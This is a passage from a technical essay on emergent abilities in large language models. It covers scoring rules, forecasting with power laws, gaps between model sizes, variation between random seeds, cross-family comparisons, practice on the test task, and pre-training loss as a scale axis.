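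On eight other BIG-bench tasks, which ask models to follow deliberately unnatural patterns in the prompt, the formula did less well. Performance on five of them improved faster than the formula predicts, a pattern Hu and colleagues call accelerated emergence. On the other three, some of the smallest models never passed within the limit. Each task had only 20 questions, so the exact shapes of the curves are uncertain.

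Hu and colleagues prove that combining several steps cannot explain the acceleration if each step follows the formula. In that case, progress is fastest at first, while the easier steps improve, and then slows as the hardest step limits performance. They propose that a model contains several internal circuits that can each solve the task, and that a circuit which improves quickly with scale eventually overtakes the others. A curve with two circuits fitted their data better, but it has twice as many constants to adjust, and they describe their test as superficial.

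PassUntil works only when random guessing almost never succeeds. On a question with four options, a model that answers at random passes a quarter of the time, so the tester can distinguish a slight ability from luck only by measuring the difference from 25% very precisely. A model can also produce a correct written answer by accident, so Hu and colleagues removed films whose titles are common words, such as "It".

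### When only 38 will do

Wei's main reply to the mirage argument is that exact match is often what people care about. For example, someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. He sees little use in giving 37 partial credit, even though it may be closer than −2.591, and he considers any way of assigning that credit arbitrary. Hu and colleagues also object that switching to a smooth measure does not explain why exact match rises suddenly.

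The sensible scoring rule depends on the task. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Koyejo defends scoring how well a model predicts each digit of a sum in turn. Digit-by-digit scoring is useful for studying how the ability develops, but not for someone who needs the total. A translation with one wrong word may be nearly as useful as a perfect one, so exact match would badly understate a translator's ability. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best measure may depend on human preferences, and know of no study of whether people's own judgements have thresholds.

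Some thresholds are built into the task. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares a model to an athlete whose jumping height increases gradually with training, while the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, consist of a series of steps, and a mistake at one step can ruin everything that follows. The sharp rise in complete solutions is then a real change in what the model can do for its users, even if its success rate at each step rises smoothly.

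If only a fully correct answer is useful, exact match is the right measure of whether the ability is present. A model that gets 0.24% of its sums right cannot do addition for any practical purpose, and in the GPT-3 results the ability still goes from absent to present under any reasonable cut-off for usefulness. A smoother score can add advance warning. Wei agrees that such a score would be very significant if researchers could use it to predict exact match, but in his post he knew of no substantial evidence that they could.

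### From a smooth score to a forecast

The formula of Schaeffer and colleagues can be turned into a forecasting method. Taking the negative logarithm of exact match gives

−ln(exact match) = L × (N / c)^(−b).

This is another power law, so the left-hand side should follow a straight line on logarithmic axes as models grow. L changes only the height of the line, so the forecaster does not need to know it.

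On three-digit addition, the forecast for the largest GPT-3 model depends almost entirely on which smaller models the forecaster uses. A line through the 125-million and 6.7-billion-parameter models predicts a score of 2.7%. A line fitted to all seven smaller models predicts about 10%, and one through the 6.7- and 13-billion-parameter models predicts 82%, close to the actual 80.4%. But to choose that last line in advance, a forecaster would have had to disregard the five smallest models based on a single new score. The trend bends upward at about 6.7 billion parameters, so this ability would count as accelerated emergence in Hu and colleagues' terms.

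The same power law does much better once models are clearly above chance. In Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, researchers at Apple fit it to 12 benchmarks, using training compute in place of parameters. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescale the scores so that chance counts as zero:

adjusted score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance).

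On a test with four options per question, a score of 40% becomes (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 20% after correcting for guessing. The scores of models with up to 6.7 times the compute of those used for fitting were then predicted with an average error of 2.0 percentage points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on grade-school mathematics.

However, Krajewski and colleagues fitted the curves only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. Their method therefore forecasts how an ability will improve after it has appeared, but does not test whether anyone could have predicted its appearance from models that still scored near chance.

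Multiple-choice scores are also hard to derive from the smooth loss in the mirage argument, because they depend on the probabilities of the wrong answers, which that loss doesn't measure. If the probability of the correct option rises from 0.30 to 0.40 while that of one wrong option rises from 0.25 to 0.45, the loss improves but the grade falls from 1 to 0. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, conclude that a forecaster has to predict how probability shifts among the individual wrong options as well as how it increases on the right one.

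More recent work has made some progress towards the evidence Wei was looking for. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, note that small models can have indistinguishable accuracies on hard reasoning tasks. They therefore give the model a solution written by an expert and measure how well it predicts each token from the ones before it. The measures include how highly the model ranks the expert's token and how uncertain it is, with extra weight on rare or difficult tokens. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still recognise the right next step when given the earlier steps.

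Patel and colleagues used early checkpoints from a training run to forecast accuracy at up to 18 times the compute, with about half the error of existing methods. In a separate test, they used a combination of their measures to rank 18 finished models on unseen benchmarks. The average rank correlation, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on general web text. However, to learn that combination, they needed the accuracy of some of the models on other benchmarks.

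Windows on Theory raises the difficulty that nobody may know how to break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts before someone has solved it. The method also avoids this difficulty, because it takes the steps from an expert's solution. This limits the forecasts to tasks that a person or another model can already solve, at least roughly, and that someone has thought to test.

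## Gaps between model sizes and luck in training runs

A better scoring rule gets more information out of each model, but a scaling curve still has only one point for each model the developer trained. If two neighbouring models are far apart in size, a steady rise between them looks like a jump. Luck in training can also produce an apparent jump, because most families contain a single training run of each size, and a second run might have learned something that the first did not.

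### The step up to the largest model

Wei and colleagues list the training compute of the models behind their main examples. The table below, calculated from their figures, shows how much compute grows between the two largest models in each of five families. The last column gives that increase as a share of the family's full compute range, measured on a logarithmic scale.

| Family | Models listed | Two largest models | Increase in compute | Share of the axis |
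|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 13 | 69B and 137B | 4.6 times | 13% |
| PaLM | 3 | 62B and 540B | 8.7 times | 51% |
| GPT-3 | 8 | 13B and 175B | 14 times | 36% |
| Gopher | 4 | 7.1B and 280B | 43 times | 57% |
| Chinchilla | 4 | 7.1B and 70B | 66 times | 64% |

Chinchilla has the widest gap. Its largest model has only ten times as many parameters as the next largest, but according to the listed figures, DeepMind also trained it on almost seven times as much text.

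Gopher's score on the MMLU exams rises from about 25% to 60% between its two largest models. If the true curve between them is a straight line that gains about 21 points with every tenfold increase in compute, three extra models evenly spaced along it would have scored about 34, 43 and 51%. Few people would then have called the rise a jump, because it is spread over a 43-fold increase in compute.

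The published scores would look the same if the ability had appeared all at once at any point in the gap. They show only that, somewhere between the two models, the curve rises at a rate of at least 21 points per tenfold increase.

Some other jumps occur within much narrower gaps. On modified arithmetic, LaMDA's scores rise above zero within a 5.2-fold increase in compute, and GPT-3's within roughly a doubling, although reaching a high score may take a much larger increase.

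A tester can fill the gaps with models from other families, as Ruan and colleagues did, but those models differ in more than size.

### Two hundred runs of the same model

The random seed is the number that determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training text. Zhao and colleagues tested how much the seed matters by training very small transformers hundreds of times on two tasks.

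One task was to add two numbers, writing the answer backwards and with markers for the position of each digit. The other was to count upwards from one number to another. Both tested whether the models could handle longer problems than any they had seen. For addition, the models trained on lengths of up to 35 and were tested at 40. For counting, they trained on lengths of up to 30 and were tested at 60.

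Each model size had 200 training runs for addition and 250 for counting. Every addition score comes from 64,000 problems, so luck in the choice of test questions typically moves it by 0.2 points or less. Any larger difference in addition scores between two runs of the same size comes from the models themselves.

At many sizes the scores formed two clusters, one of runs that failed on the longer problems and one of runs that solved many of them. In the addition experiments, the share of successful runs (those scoring above 20%) mostly rose gradually with size, and so did their average score. But the most common score jumped from low to high at a certain size. A developer who trains one model of each size is likely to get a score near the most common one, and so will tend to see a jump.

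One change was abrupt even across the whole set of runs. The smallest addition models never succeeded, but a cluster of successful runs appeared at three layers when Zhao and colleagues varied depth, and at two attention heads per layer when they varied width. (The attention heads in a layer work in parallel.) On counting, single-layer models of every width failed at the longer length, although they were nearly perfect at the lengths in their training data. Zhao and colleagues interpret the size at which successful runs first appear as the minimum capacity for the task. That size is well below the one at which most runs succeed, so a curve with one run per size would tend to put the threshold too high.

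They also drew curves connecting runs of different sizes that shared a seed number. With the same data and settings, some seeds gave a sudden jump and others a steady climb. The curves they display are extremes picked from hundreds, so they do not show how common each shape is. Sharing a seed number also does not link the runs in any meaningful way, because the same seed produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes. Each curve is therefore a series of independent draws, but so is the scaling curve of a published model family with one run per size.

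### Five sizes and a straight line

Suppose models of five increasing sizes learn an ability with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and a run scores 100% if it learns the ability and 0% if it doesn't. Averaged over many runs, the scores rise in a straight line from 10% to 90%. With only one run at each size, luck alone can produce a jump.

A developer who trains only one model of each size never sees that line. The chance of three failures followed by two successes, for example, is

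0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.198.

The possible results are:

| Scores, smallest model to largest (%) | Chance |
|---|---|
| 0, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 8.5% |
| 0, 0, 100, 100, 100 | 19.8% |
| 0, 0, 0, 100, 100 | 19.8% |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 100 | 8.5% |
| All five the same | 1.9% |
| A larger model fails where a smaller one succeeded | 41.4% |

About 57% of such developers (the first four rows) would see a single jump from 0 to 100%, but they would disagree about the model size at which it happens. Most of the others would see at least one larger model do worse than a smaller one, and might blame a noisy test.

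Averaging a few runs still leaves a large error. With 10 runs of the middle size, the standard error of the average is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10) ≈ 0.16, or 16 points, which is nearly as large as the 20-point difference between neighbouring sizes. With 200 runs, it falls to about 3.5 points.

Real training runs rarely split cleanly into scores of 100% and 0%. GPT-3's 13-billion-parameter model got 8.4% of three-digit sums right, which looks like a result between a failed run and a fully successful one. If luck affected how GPT-3's scores changed with model size, the scores of successful runs must also have been rising with size, as they did in the addition experiments.

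### Exam questions and English grammar

Zhao and colleagues looked for the same clusters in more realistic language models, but training them from scratch dozens of times would have taken too much compute. Instead, they took two open Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones. They then trained the whole model further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. The main text gives 80 runs for each mixture, although an appendix gives 20 for the plots of the larger model.

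When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs of the smaller model scored near 0%. With a 10% share, some runs clustered near 0% and the others scored 25% or above. With a share above 20%, every run scored around or above chance. The larger model reached that level in every run with a 10% share, so adding parameters had a similar effect to adding examples.

A score near 0% on a four-option test is far worse than guessing and means that the model did not give valid answers. The split at 10% therefore mainly separates runs that had learned the multiple-choice format from runs that had not, and is weaker evidence of how much they knew about history or law.

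In the other experiment, models turned statements into questions. To make a question from "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", an English speaker moves the main auxiliary verb, "does", to the front. A model might instead learn to move whichever auxiliary comes first, which gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The example questions in the training data fitted both rules, but the test contained only sentences for which the two rules give different questions. A model therefore scores 100% if it follows the English rule and 0% if it moves the first auxiliary.

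Zhao and colleagues trained 80 small transformers from scratch in each setting. In one comparison, 90% of the plain statements in the training data had a structure that favours the English rule. The scores of three-layer models formed a single cluster around 70%, which suggests that they applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most runs scored 100% but some scored 0%, so the larger models were more consistent within a run but varied more between runs. A developer with one run at each size could therefore have seen the score rise by about 30 points or fall by about 70.

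To test whether all-or-nothing scoring had produced these clusters, Zhao and colleagues rescored the addition runs by the highest loss on any token in the answer, which changes continuously as the model's probabilities change. The runs still formed clusters, and they also clustered when scored by loss on MMLU and the grammar task. For some of the MMLU runs, loss revealed separate groups among models with equally poor accuracy.

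The researchers also applied Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of scores is from the closest distribution with a single peak. For the smaller model's MMLU loss at the 10% mixture, p was below 0.001, so scores drawn from a single-peaked distribution would look this far from a single peak less than once in a thousand tries. The grammar results were also statistically significant. These results make it unlikely that the clusters are due to how the researchers drew the plots, though the test does not show how many peaks there are or what causes them.

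By contrast, the distribution of loss on the training text across the 80 runs had a single smooth peak. Two models can therefore have the same average loss even though only one has the ability.

This evidence weakens the claim that scoring rules explain apparent jumps, because individual runs differ sharply even under a continuous measure. It also weakens the claim that models gain an ability at a certain size, because runs of the same size can either have the ability or lack it.

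It is less clear how far the result extends to large models. The networks trained from scratch are tiny. The Qwen2.5 runs share almost all of their starting weights, so they may vary less than separately trained models would. But damaging a finished model and giving it limited data to recover could also produce failures that ordinary training does not.

### More sizes or more runs

Gaps between model sizes and luck in training runs can produce the same published curve, but different experiments reveal them. Suppose DeepMind went back and trained more models in Gopher's size gap, where the score jumps from 25% to 60%. The scores below are invented.

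| What happens in the gap | One run at each of three extra sizes | Many runs of the middle size |
|---|---|---|
| Every run climbs steadily | 34, 43, 51 | all near 43 |
| Every run changes at the same threshold | 25, 25, 60 | all near 25 |
| The chance of success rises steadily | 25, 25, 60 or 60, 25, 60, for example | half at 25, half at 60 |

Testing extra model sizes is enough to identify a steady climb, because the new scores fall between the old ones. It may not distinguish a threshold shared by all runs from luck, since both can produce scores of 25%, 25% and 60%. Repeating the training run at a single size is a better way to tell these two apart. If each run at the middle size has an even chance of success, five runs would all succeed or all fail only about 6% of the time.

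The average score can be the same whether scores climb steadily with model size or the chance of a successful run rises. If the chances of success at the three extra sizes are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the averages are 34, 43 and 51%, the same as in the steady climb. Researchers therefore need to publish the score of each training run as well.

Papers seldom report repeated training runs of the same model size because these take so much compute. Five runs of the middle size would take about 4.2 × 10²³ FLOPs, roughly three-quarters of the compute used to train the largest Gopher model.

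### How much ordinary models vary

The largest study of random seeds in full-sized language models, *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024), found much smaller differences. It covered ten 7-billion-parameter models, each trained on 210 billion tokens. The models had the same design, data and data order, and differed only in their starting weights.

| Test | Items | Chance level | Average final score | Standard deviation between seeds (points) |
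|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | 10,042 | 25% | 70.1% | 0.2 |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 1,165 | 25% | 39.7% | 0.8 |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 1,319 | 0% | 4.1% | 0.4 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 164 | 0% | 11.9% | 1.1 |
| Cause and effect (COPA) | 100 | 50% | 78.8% | 2.2 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 25% | 25.9% | 0.6 |

The last column is an average over 21 checkpoints. The biggest differences are on the two tests with the fewest items. On every test, the variation between seeds is smaller than the margin of error due to the limited number of items.

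If half the runs scored 25% and half scored 60%, the standard deviation would be 17.5 points, about 30 times the figure for MMLU. But all ten models were still close to chance on MMLU when training ended. When Madaan and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model for longer, its MMLU score jumped at around 800 billion tokens, on both accuracy and a continuous measure. The ten runs stopped at about a quarter of that amount, so they can be used to estimate how much scores vary before the jump, but not whether some seeds would have jumped much earlier than others.

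How much scores vary between training runs on one test is a poor guide to how much they vary on another. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model differed by at most 0.5 points in their average score over several tests, but by 1.6 points on a test of grammar. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in accuracy between eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even when the order of the data was fixed, though HellaSwag scores were relatively stable.

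*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence across several sizes. It adds 45 training runs to Pythia, a family of open models, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Unlike the Qwen2.5 runs, these were separate from start to finish. Accuracy was generally consistent between seeds. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, both at the largest size and with sudden spikes in training loss.

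Van der Wal and colleagues called a run an outlier if its score was more than two standard deviations from the average for its model size. That rule finds rare failures but would miss an even split between high-scoring and low-scoring runs, because each group would be only about one standard deviation from the average. An even split would still have produced a wide spread of scores, and they did not see a wide spread on the tests where the models beat chance. All the models scored at chance on four harder tests, so those tests cannot show whether luck affects the appearance of an ability.

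Runs with similar scores also disagreed a good deal on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and found that it settled at about 0.5. Two runs can have the same accuracy while getting different questions right, so scores on a test that averages over many skills may look stable even if the skills each run acquires depend on luck.

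Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found this kind of luck in the same 50 runs by testing one narrow skill at a time. In one task, the model sees a string of digits, then the same string without its last digit, and must supply that digit. They counted the skill as present if the finished model's most probable next token was correct. Some of the smaller models never learned it, depending on the seed, but all ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied a lot between runs.

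The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between consecutive checkpoints, so an all-or-nothing score did not cause the jump. Baherwani and colleagues traced the rise to attention heads that had begun to focus on the relevant earlier tokens. When they copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads into the checkpoint just before the rise, most of the improvement appeared there. This is more direct evidence of a sudden internal change than any scaling curve can provide.

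Their result fits Zhao and colleagues' account, and it comes from models that share no training. But each task consisted of a single prompt. Models began to solve different prompts for the same skill at different points in training, so scores on a test with hundreds of prompts would probably rise more smoothly. Whether the 410-million-parameter models succeed also depends on the prompt. All ten solved the main example, but a follow-up analysis limited to runs that solved every example included only seven.

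Seeds may matter less as models grow. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained from different seeds. The models grew apart early in training and later became more alike again, faster at larger sizes, but the smallest models never did. Luck may still affect whether a larger model gains a new ability. In the experiments with clusters, the split appeared where models were only just large enough for the task, and a harder task could produce a split at a much larger size.

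### Present in one run, in most runs or on average

The absence-to-presence criterion does not specify how many runs must have an ability before it counts as present. In the five-size example, the size at which the ability first appears depends on this threshold. If one successful run is enough, a developer with 200 runs of each size would almost certainly find the ability in the smallest models. If the average score must exceed 20%, the ability first appears at the second size, and if more than half of the runs must succeed, it first appears at the fourth.

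Requiring one successful run is the right standard for deciding whether models of a given size can have the ability at all. It is also sensible for a dangerous ability, since a developer who releases a model needs to worry about the run that succeeds. Requiring success in most runs suits someone choosing what size of model to train for a particular job. The average is the least useful of the three, because it may not match any actual model's score. At the middle size in the example, the average is 50%, but every run scores either 0% or 100%.

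Zhao and colleagues argue that a forecaster must predict both the chance that a training run succeeds and how well a successful run performs. Reporting those two numbers separately would also make it much clearer what calling an ability "present" means, although for large models the chance of success could only be a rough estimate.

It takes more training runs to show that models of a given size lack an ability than to show that they can have it, because a single failed run does not rule out success in the next one. Even if 10% of runs succeed, 29 runs in a row will all fail about 5% of the time, so it takes 29 failures to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 10%. Nobody has trained that many copies of GPT-3. When a table of emergent abilities lists an ability as absent below some size, the evidence is usually one model of each smaller size that lacked it.

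Breakthroughness also depends on which training runs are used. In the five-size example, the index is undefined for each clean jump because the score doesn't change in at least three of the steps between sizes. For the average scores, the index has the same value as for a straight line. Researchers with several runs per size could calculate the index for many combinations of runs and report the range.

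For the forecast criterion, luck limits how accurately anyone can predict the score of a single run. Suppose a forecaster knows the true averages for the three smallest sizes and correctly predicts an average of 70% at the fourth. The developer then trains one model, which scores either 100% or 0%. If the allowed error is 20 points, the ability counts as emergent in the 70% of cases where the run succeeds, even though the forecast was as good as possible. A fairer method would be to forecast a 70% chance of success and judge the forecaster over many such predictions.

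The allowed error should therefore reflect variation between training runs as well as the number of test items. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found a way to estimate that variation on ordinary benchmarks without training many models, using the fluctuation in scores between the last checkpoints of a single run. They trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, varying the starting weights in ten and the data order in the other ten. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between these runs also tended to fluctuate more between the last checkpoints of a single run, with R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order. Their forecasts of a 13-billion-parameter model's scores also tended to have larger errors on benchmarks with larger fluctuations.

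This shortcut would probably fail for an ability that only some runs learn. Baherwani and colleagues found that a model that had learned one of their tasks did not later lose it. The last checkpoints of any one run would therefore all show the same result, and the developer would have no sign that another seed could have given the opposite one.

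## Comparing models from different families and choosing the scale axis

Two runs of the same recipe differ only by chance, but models from different families also differ in design, data and training. The absence-to-presence criterion requires ordering models by size, and models from different families may not have a clear order.

### The same models in different orders

The table below uses figures from Wei and colleagues for five well-known models.

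| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | 62B | 780B | 2.90 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70B | 1,340B | 5.63 × 10²³ |
| LaMDA | 137B | 674B | 5.54 × 10²³ |
| GPT-3 | 175B | 300B | 3.14 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 280B | 325B | 5.46 × 10²³ |

Gopher has the most parameters and PaLM 62B the fewest. Chinchilla was trained on the most tokens, followed by PaLM 62B, and GPT-3 was trained on the fewest. Gopher, LaMDA and Chinchilla are within about 3% of each other in compute.

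DeepMind made up for Chinchilla's smaller size by training it on about four times as much text as Gopher. Wei and colleagues list 26 MMLU topics as emergent in Gopher at 280 billion parameters and 30 in Chinchilla at 70 billion. The Chinchilla results show that these exams don't require 280 billion parameters, although the Gopher results alone might suggest they do. Results from both families are consistent with a threshold below 5.5 × 10²³ FLOPs.

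The choice of scale axis also affects how sharp a rise looks. Chinchilla's MMLU score rises above chance between its two largest models, which differ by a factor of 10 in parameters and 66 in compute. On a log10 scale, these gaps are 1.0 and 1.8, so the rise looks 1.8 times as steep against parameters as against compute. For Gopher, the choice makes almost no difference because its two largest models were trained on similar amounts of text.

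Training compute is usually a fairer scale axis than parameter count for comparing families, but it doesn't suit every ability. Wei and colleagues suggest that answering factual questions from memory may require enough parameters to store the facts. Parameter counts can mislead when comparing mixture-of-experts models with ordinary ones. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it can have far more parameters than an ordinary model trained with the same compute.

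Loss is a fourth way to order models. Wei and colleagues also plotted the MMLU scores of Gopher and Chinchilla against perplexity on WikiText103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The curves looked much like those for compute because perplexity and compute were closely correlated in these two families. Wei and colleagues warn that the correlation may not last, since a model that can look up passages in a database, for example, may predict text well with less compute and fewer parameters.

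### Pooling families

An ability can meet the criterion for emergence within one model family but fail it when several families are plotted on one curve. For example, according to Wei and colleagues, answering questions in Persian required both PaLM's training data and 62 billion parameters. In order of compute, the ability is absent in PaLM 8B, present in PaLM 62B, absent in GPT-3 and absent in LaMDA, so no level of compute separates the models that have it from those that lack it. No number of training tokens separates them either, because PaLM 8B trained on as many tokens as PaLM 62B. Within the PaLM family, the ability goes from absent to present as parameters increase, as the criterion requires.

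PaLM 62B beat chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks on which the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not. These tasks include answering questions in Persian, solving cryptic crossword clues and logic grid puzzles, spotting anachronisms, and naming films from emoji. Training PaLM 62B took 8% less compute than training GPT-3 and about half as much as training LaMDA. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in design may explain its lead, but nobody has tested each difference separately, because that would require training many large models.

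On BIG-bench arithmetic, both GPT-3 and LaMDA go from near zero to clearly above it, GPT-3 at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs (13 billion parameters) and LaMDA at about 10²³ FLOPs (68 billion). The apparent fivefold difference in compute is very uncertain because of the gaps between model sizes. GPT-3's threshold could be anywhere between 1.20 and 2.31 × 10²² FLOPs, and LaMDA's anywhere between 2.30 and 12.0 × 10²², so LaMDA may have needed anywhere from almost the same compute as GPT-3 to ten times as much.

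The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model and the 29-billion-parameter LaMDA model used almost the same training compute, but only the GPT-3 model scored above zero. The LaMDA model has more than twice as many parameters but was trained on less than half as many tokens. The difference in scores must therefore come from something other than total compute, perhaps how each developer divided it between parameters and text, or the text itself.

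A threshold can also move after researchers find a better method. The first study of instruction finetuning that Wei and colleagues cite found that the technique helped only models with at least 68 billion parameters. Soon afterwards, Sanh and colleagues produced similar behaviour in an 11-billion-parameter encoder-decoder model, which reads the input with one part of the network and writes the answer with another. This design usually benefits more from finetuning. The ability may still be emergent within each family, since even smaller encoder-decoder models might fail. But 68 billion parameters was the threshold for only one combination of training method and model design, and Wei and colleagues accept that the scale at which an ability first appears is not a fixed property of the ability.

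When models come from different families, at least five other differences can affect the verdict:

| What differs | Example | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | PaLM's text included more code and more languages than LaMDA's | An ability appears in a smaller model because its data contained more relevant text |
| Tokenisation | PaLM's tokeniser splits numbers into single digits | Arithmetic may be easier to learn than with irregular chunks of digits |
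| Architecture | An 11-billion-parameter encoder-decoder model could follow instructions | The threshold moves to a smaller size |
| Finetuning | Human raters preferred a finetuned 1.3-billion-parameter model, InstructGPT, to much larger models | A small model seems to have an ability that larger ones lack |
| Prompt format | Testers can present MMLU questions with lettered options or score each answer as a continuation of the question | A model seems to lack knowledge when it lacks practice with the format |

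### Practice on the test task

The last two differences have become more important as developers have started to prepare models for well-known benchmarks. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) distinguishes this preparation from cheating by training on the test questions themselves, which leaks the answers. Training on other multiple-choice questions, for example, gives a model practice at the kind of task in the test. This is legitimate but can distort comparisons with models that had less practice.

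They tested 56 base models (models without a separate finetuning stage) with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They divided the models at November 2023, because around then developers' technical reports began to mention practices such as including instructions in the pre-training data or choosing the data mixture by its effect on benchmark scores. They then fitted the formula

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × new + r.

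C is training compute, r is the chance level, and c is the point on the logarithmic scale where scores begin to differ from chance. The variable "new" is 1 for models trained after the cut-off date and 0 for the rest, so θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute.

Newer models led older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on grade-school mathematics. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then finetuned every model on the same data before testing it, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 practice problems for mathematics. The lead shrank to half a point on each test and was no longer statistically significant, mostly because the older models improved a lot.

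Changing the question format had a similar effect. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the option to which the model assigns the highest probability counts as its answer. In the lettered format, the prompt also lists all four options, and the model answers with a letter.

| Gap between newer and older models (points) | Cloze | Lettered | Lettered, after equal finetuning |
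|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7 | 0.5 |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

Newer models did better only with lettered options, which suggests that much of their lead came from practice at multiple-choice questions. Knowing more science should have helped them in both formats. Memorised test answers are a less likely explanation, because on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag the gap between newer and older models appeared only when the questions were converted from their usual format to the lettered one.

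Training on a task can also determine whether a model is judged to have an ability. Every Pythia model scores at chance on MMLU, while the Qwen1.5 and Llama 2 families do not. After equal finetuning, the scores of all three families followed nearly the same curve when plotted against compute. A tester who pooled the families without this finetuning might conclude that Pythia lacked some basic capacity.

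To see how practice affects emergence, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took the older models and tested them on MMLU at several points during finetuning.

| Finetuning examples seen | Compute at which scores leave chance (FLOPs) | R² of a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 |

The point of emergence fell by a factor of 23, from about the scale of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to that of the 410-million-parameter one. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute also fitted the results much better. The fitted formula still has a threshold, so it would be more exact to say that the threshold moved down towards the smallest models in the study than that emergence gradually disappeared, as the paper describes it. The benefit to a forecaster is the same either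 way, because many more of the small models now give useful scores.

These results also bear on the argument about scoring rules. The jump on MMLU remained when the Brier score replaced accuracy, but finetuning largely removed it even though accuracy was still the measure. The cloze format also gave smoother curves. Part of what looked like a sudden gain in knowledge may therefore have been models learning to answer multiple-choice questions with lettered options.

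However, the result of equal finetuning depends on the training data, so it is not a neutral correction. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* also argues that unequal practice on a task distorts model rankings.

But that 2026 paper also points out that the same base model can perform very differently after finetuning on different sets of reasoning problems. The training questions that accompany MMLU mainly require reading comprehension, while the test covers general knowledge. Because MMLU has no formal training set, Snell and colleagues finetuned models on its test questions and evaluated them on a separate validation set when forecasting MMLU scores.

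Finetuning also changes which ability the tester is measuring. A developer who wants to know what users could get from a model with some effort should look at its finetuned score, which shows what it can do after training on the task. Someone choosing a model to use as it is should look at the few-shot score, which shows what it can do with a handful of examples.

### Loss as the scale axis

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) propose using pre-training loss instead of model size as the scale axis. They call an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. A small model trained for a long time can reach the same loss as a large model trained briefly, and the two then sit at the same point on this axis.

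Du and colleagues trained three main models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested checkpoints about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. All the models used the same data, tokeniser and basic design. They evaluated the models on 12 tests, six in each language.

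On every test, models with the same loss had about the same score, whatever their size. On eight tests, including reading comprehension and trivia, scores improved steadily from the start. The other four tests were MMLU, a set of Chinese exams called C-Eval, and grade-school mathematics in English and Chinese. Scores on these stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb.

When Du and colleagues put compute on the scale axis instead, the three main models followed separate curves on most tests. This is partly because models that have used equal compute can be at very different stages of training. The 1.5-billion-parameter model used about as much compute in its whole run of 3 trillion tokens as the 32-billion-parameter model used on its first 140 billion tokens, less than 6% of the larger model's run.

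Their formula for an emergent ability is

score above chance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise,

where L is the loss, η is the threshold, and f rises as loss falls. To connect this with model size, they use a scaling law for models trained on a fixed number of tokens:

L = L∞ + (N₀ / N)^α.

N is the number of parameters, L∞ is the loss that an extremely large model would approach, and N₀ and α are constants. Setting L equal to η gives the size at which the ability appears:

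N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α).

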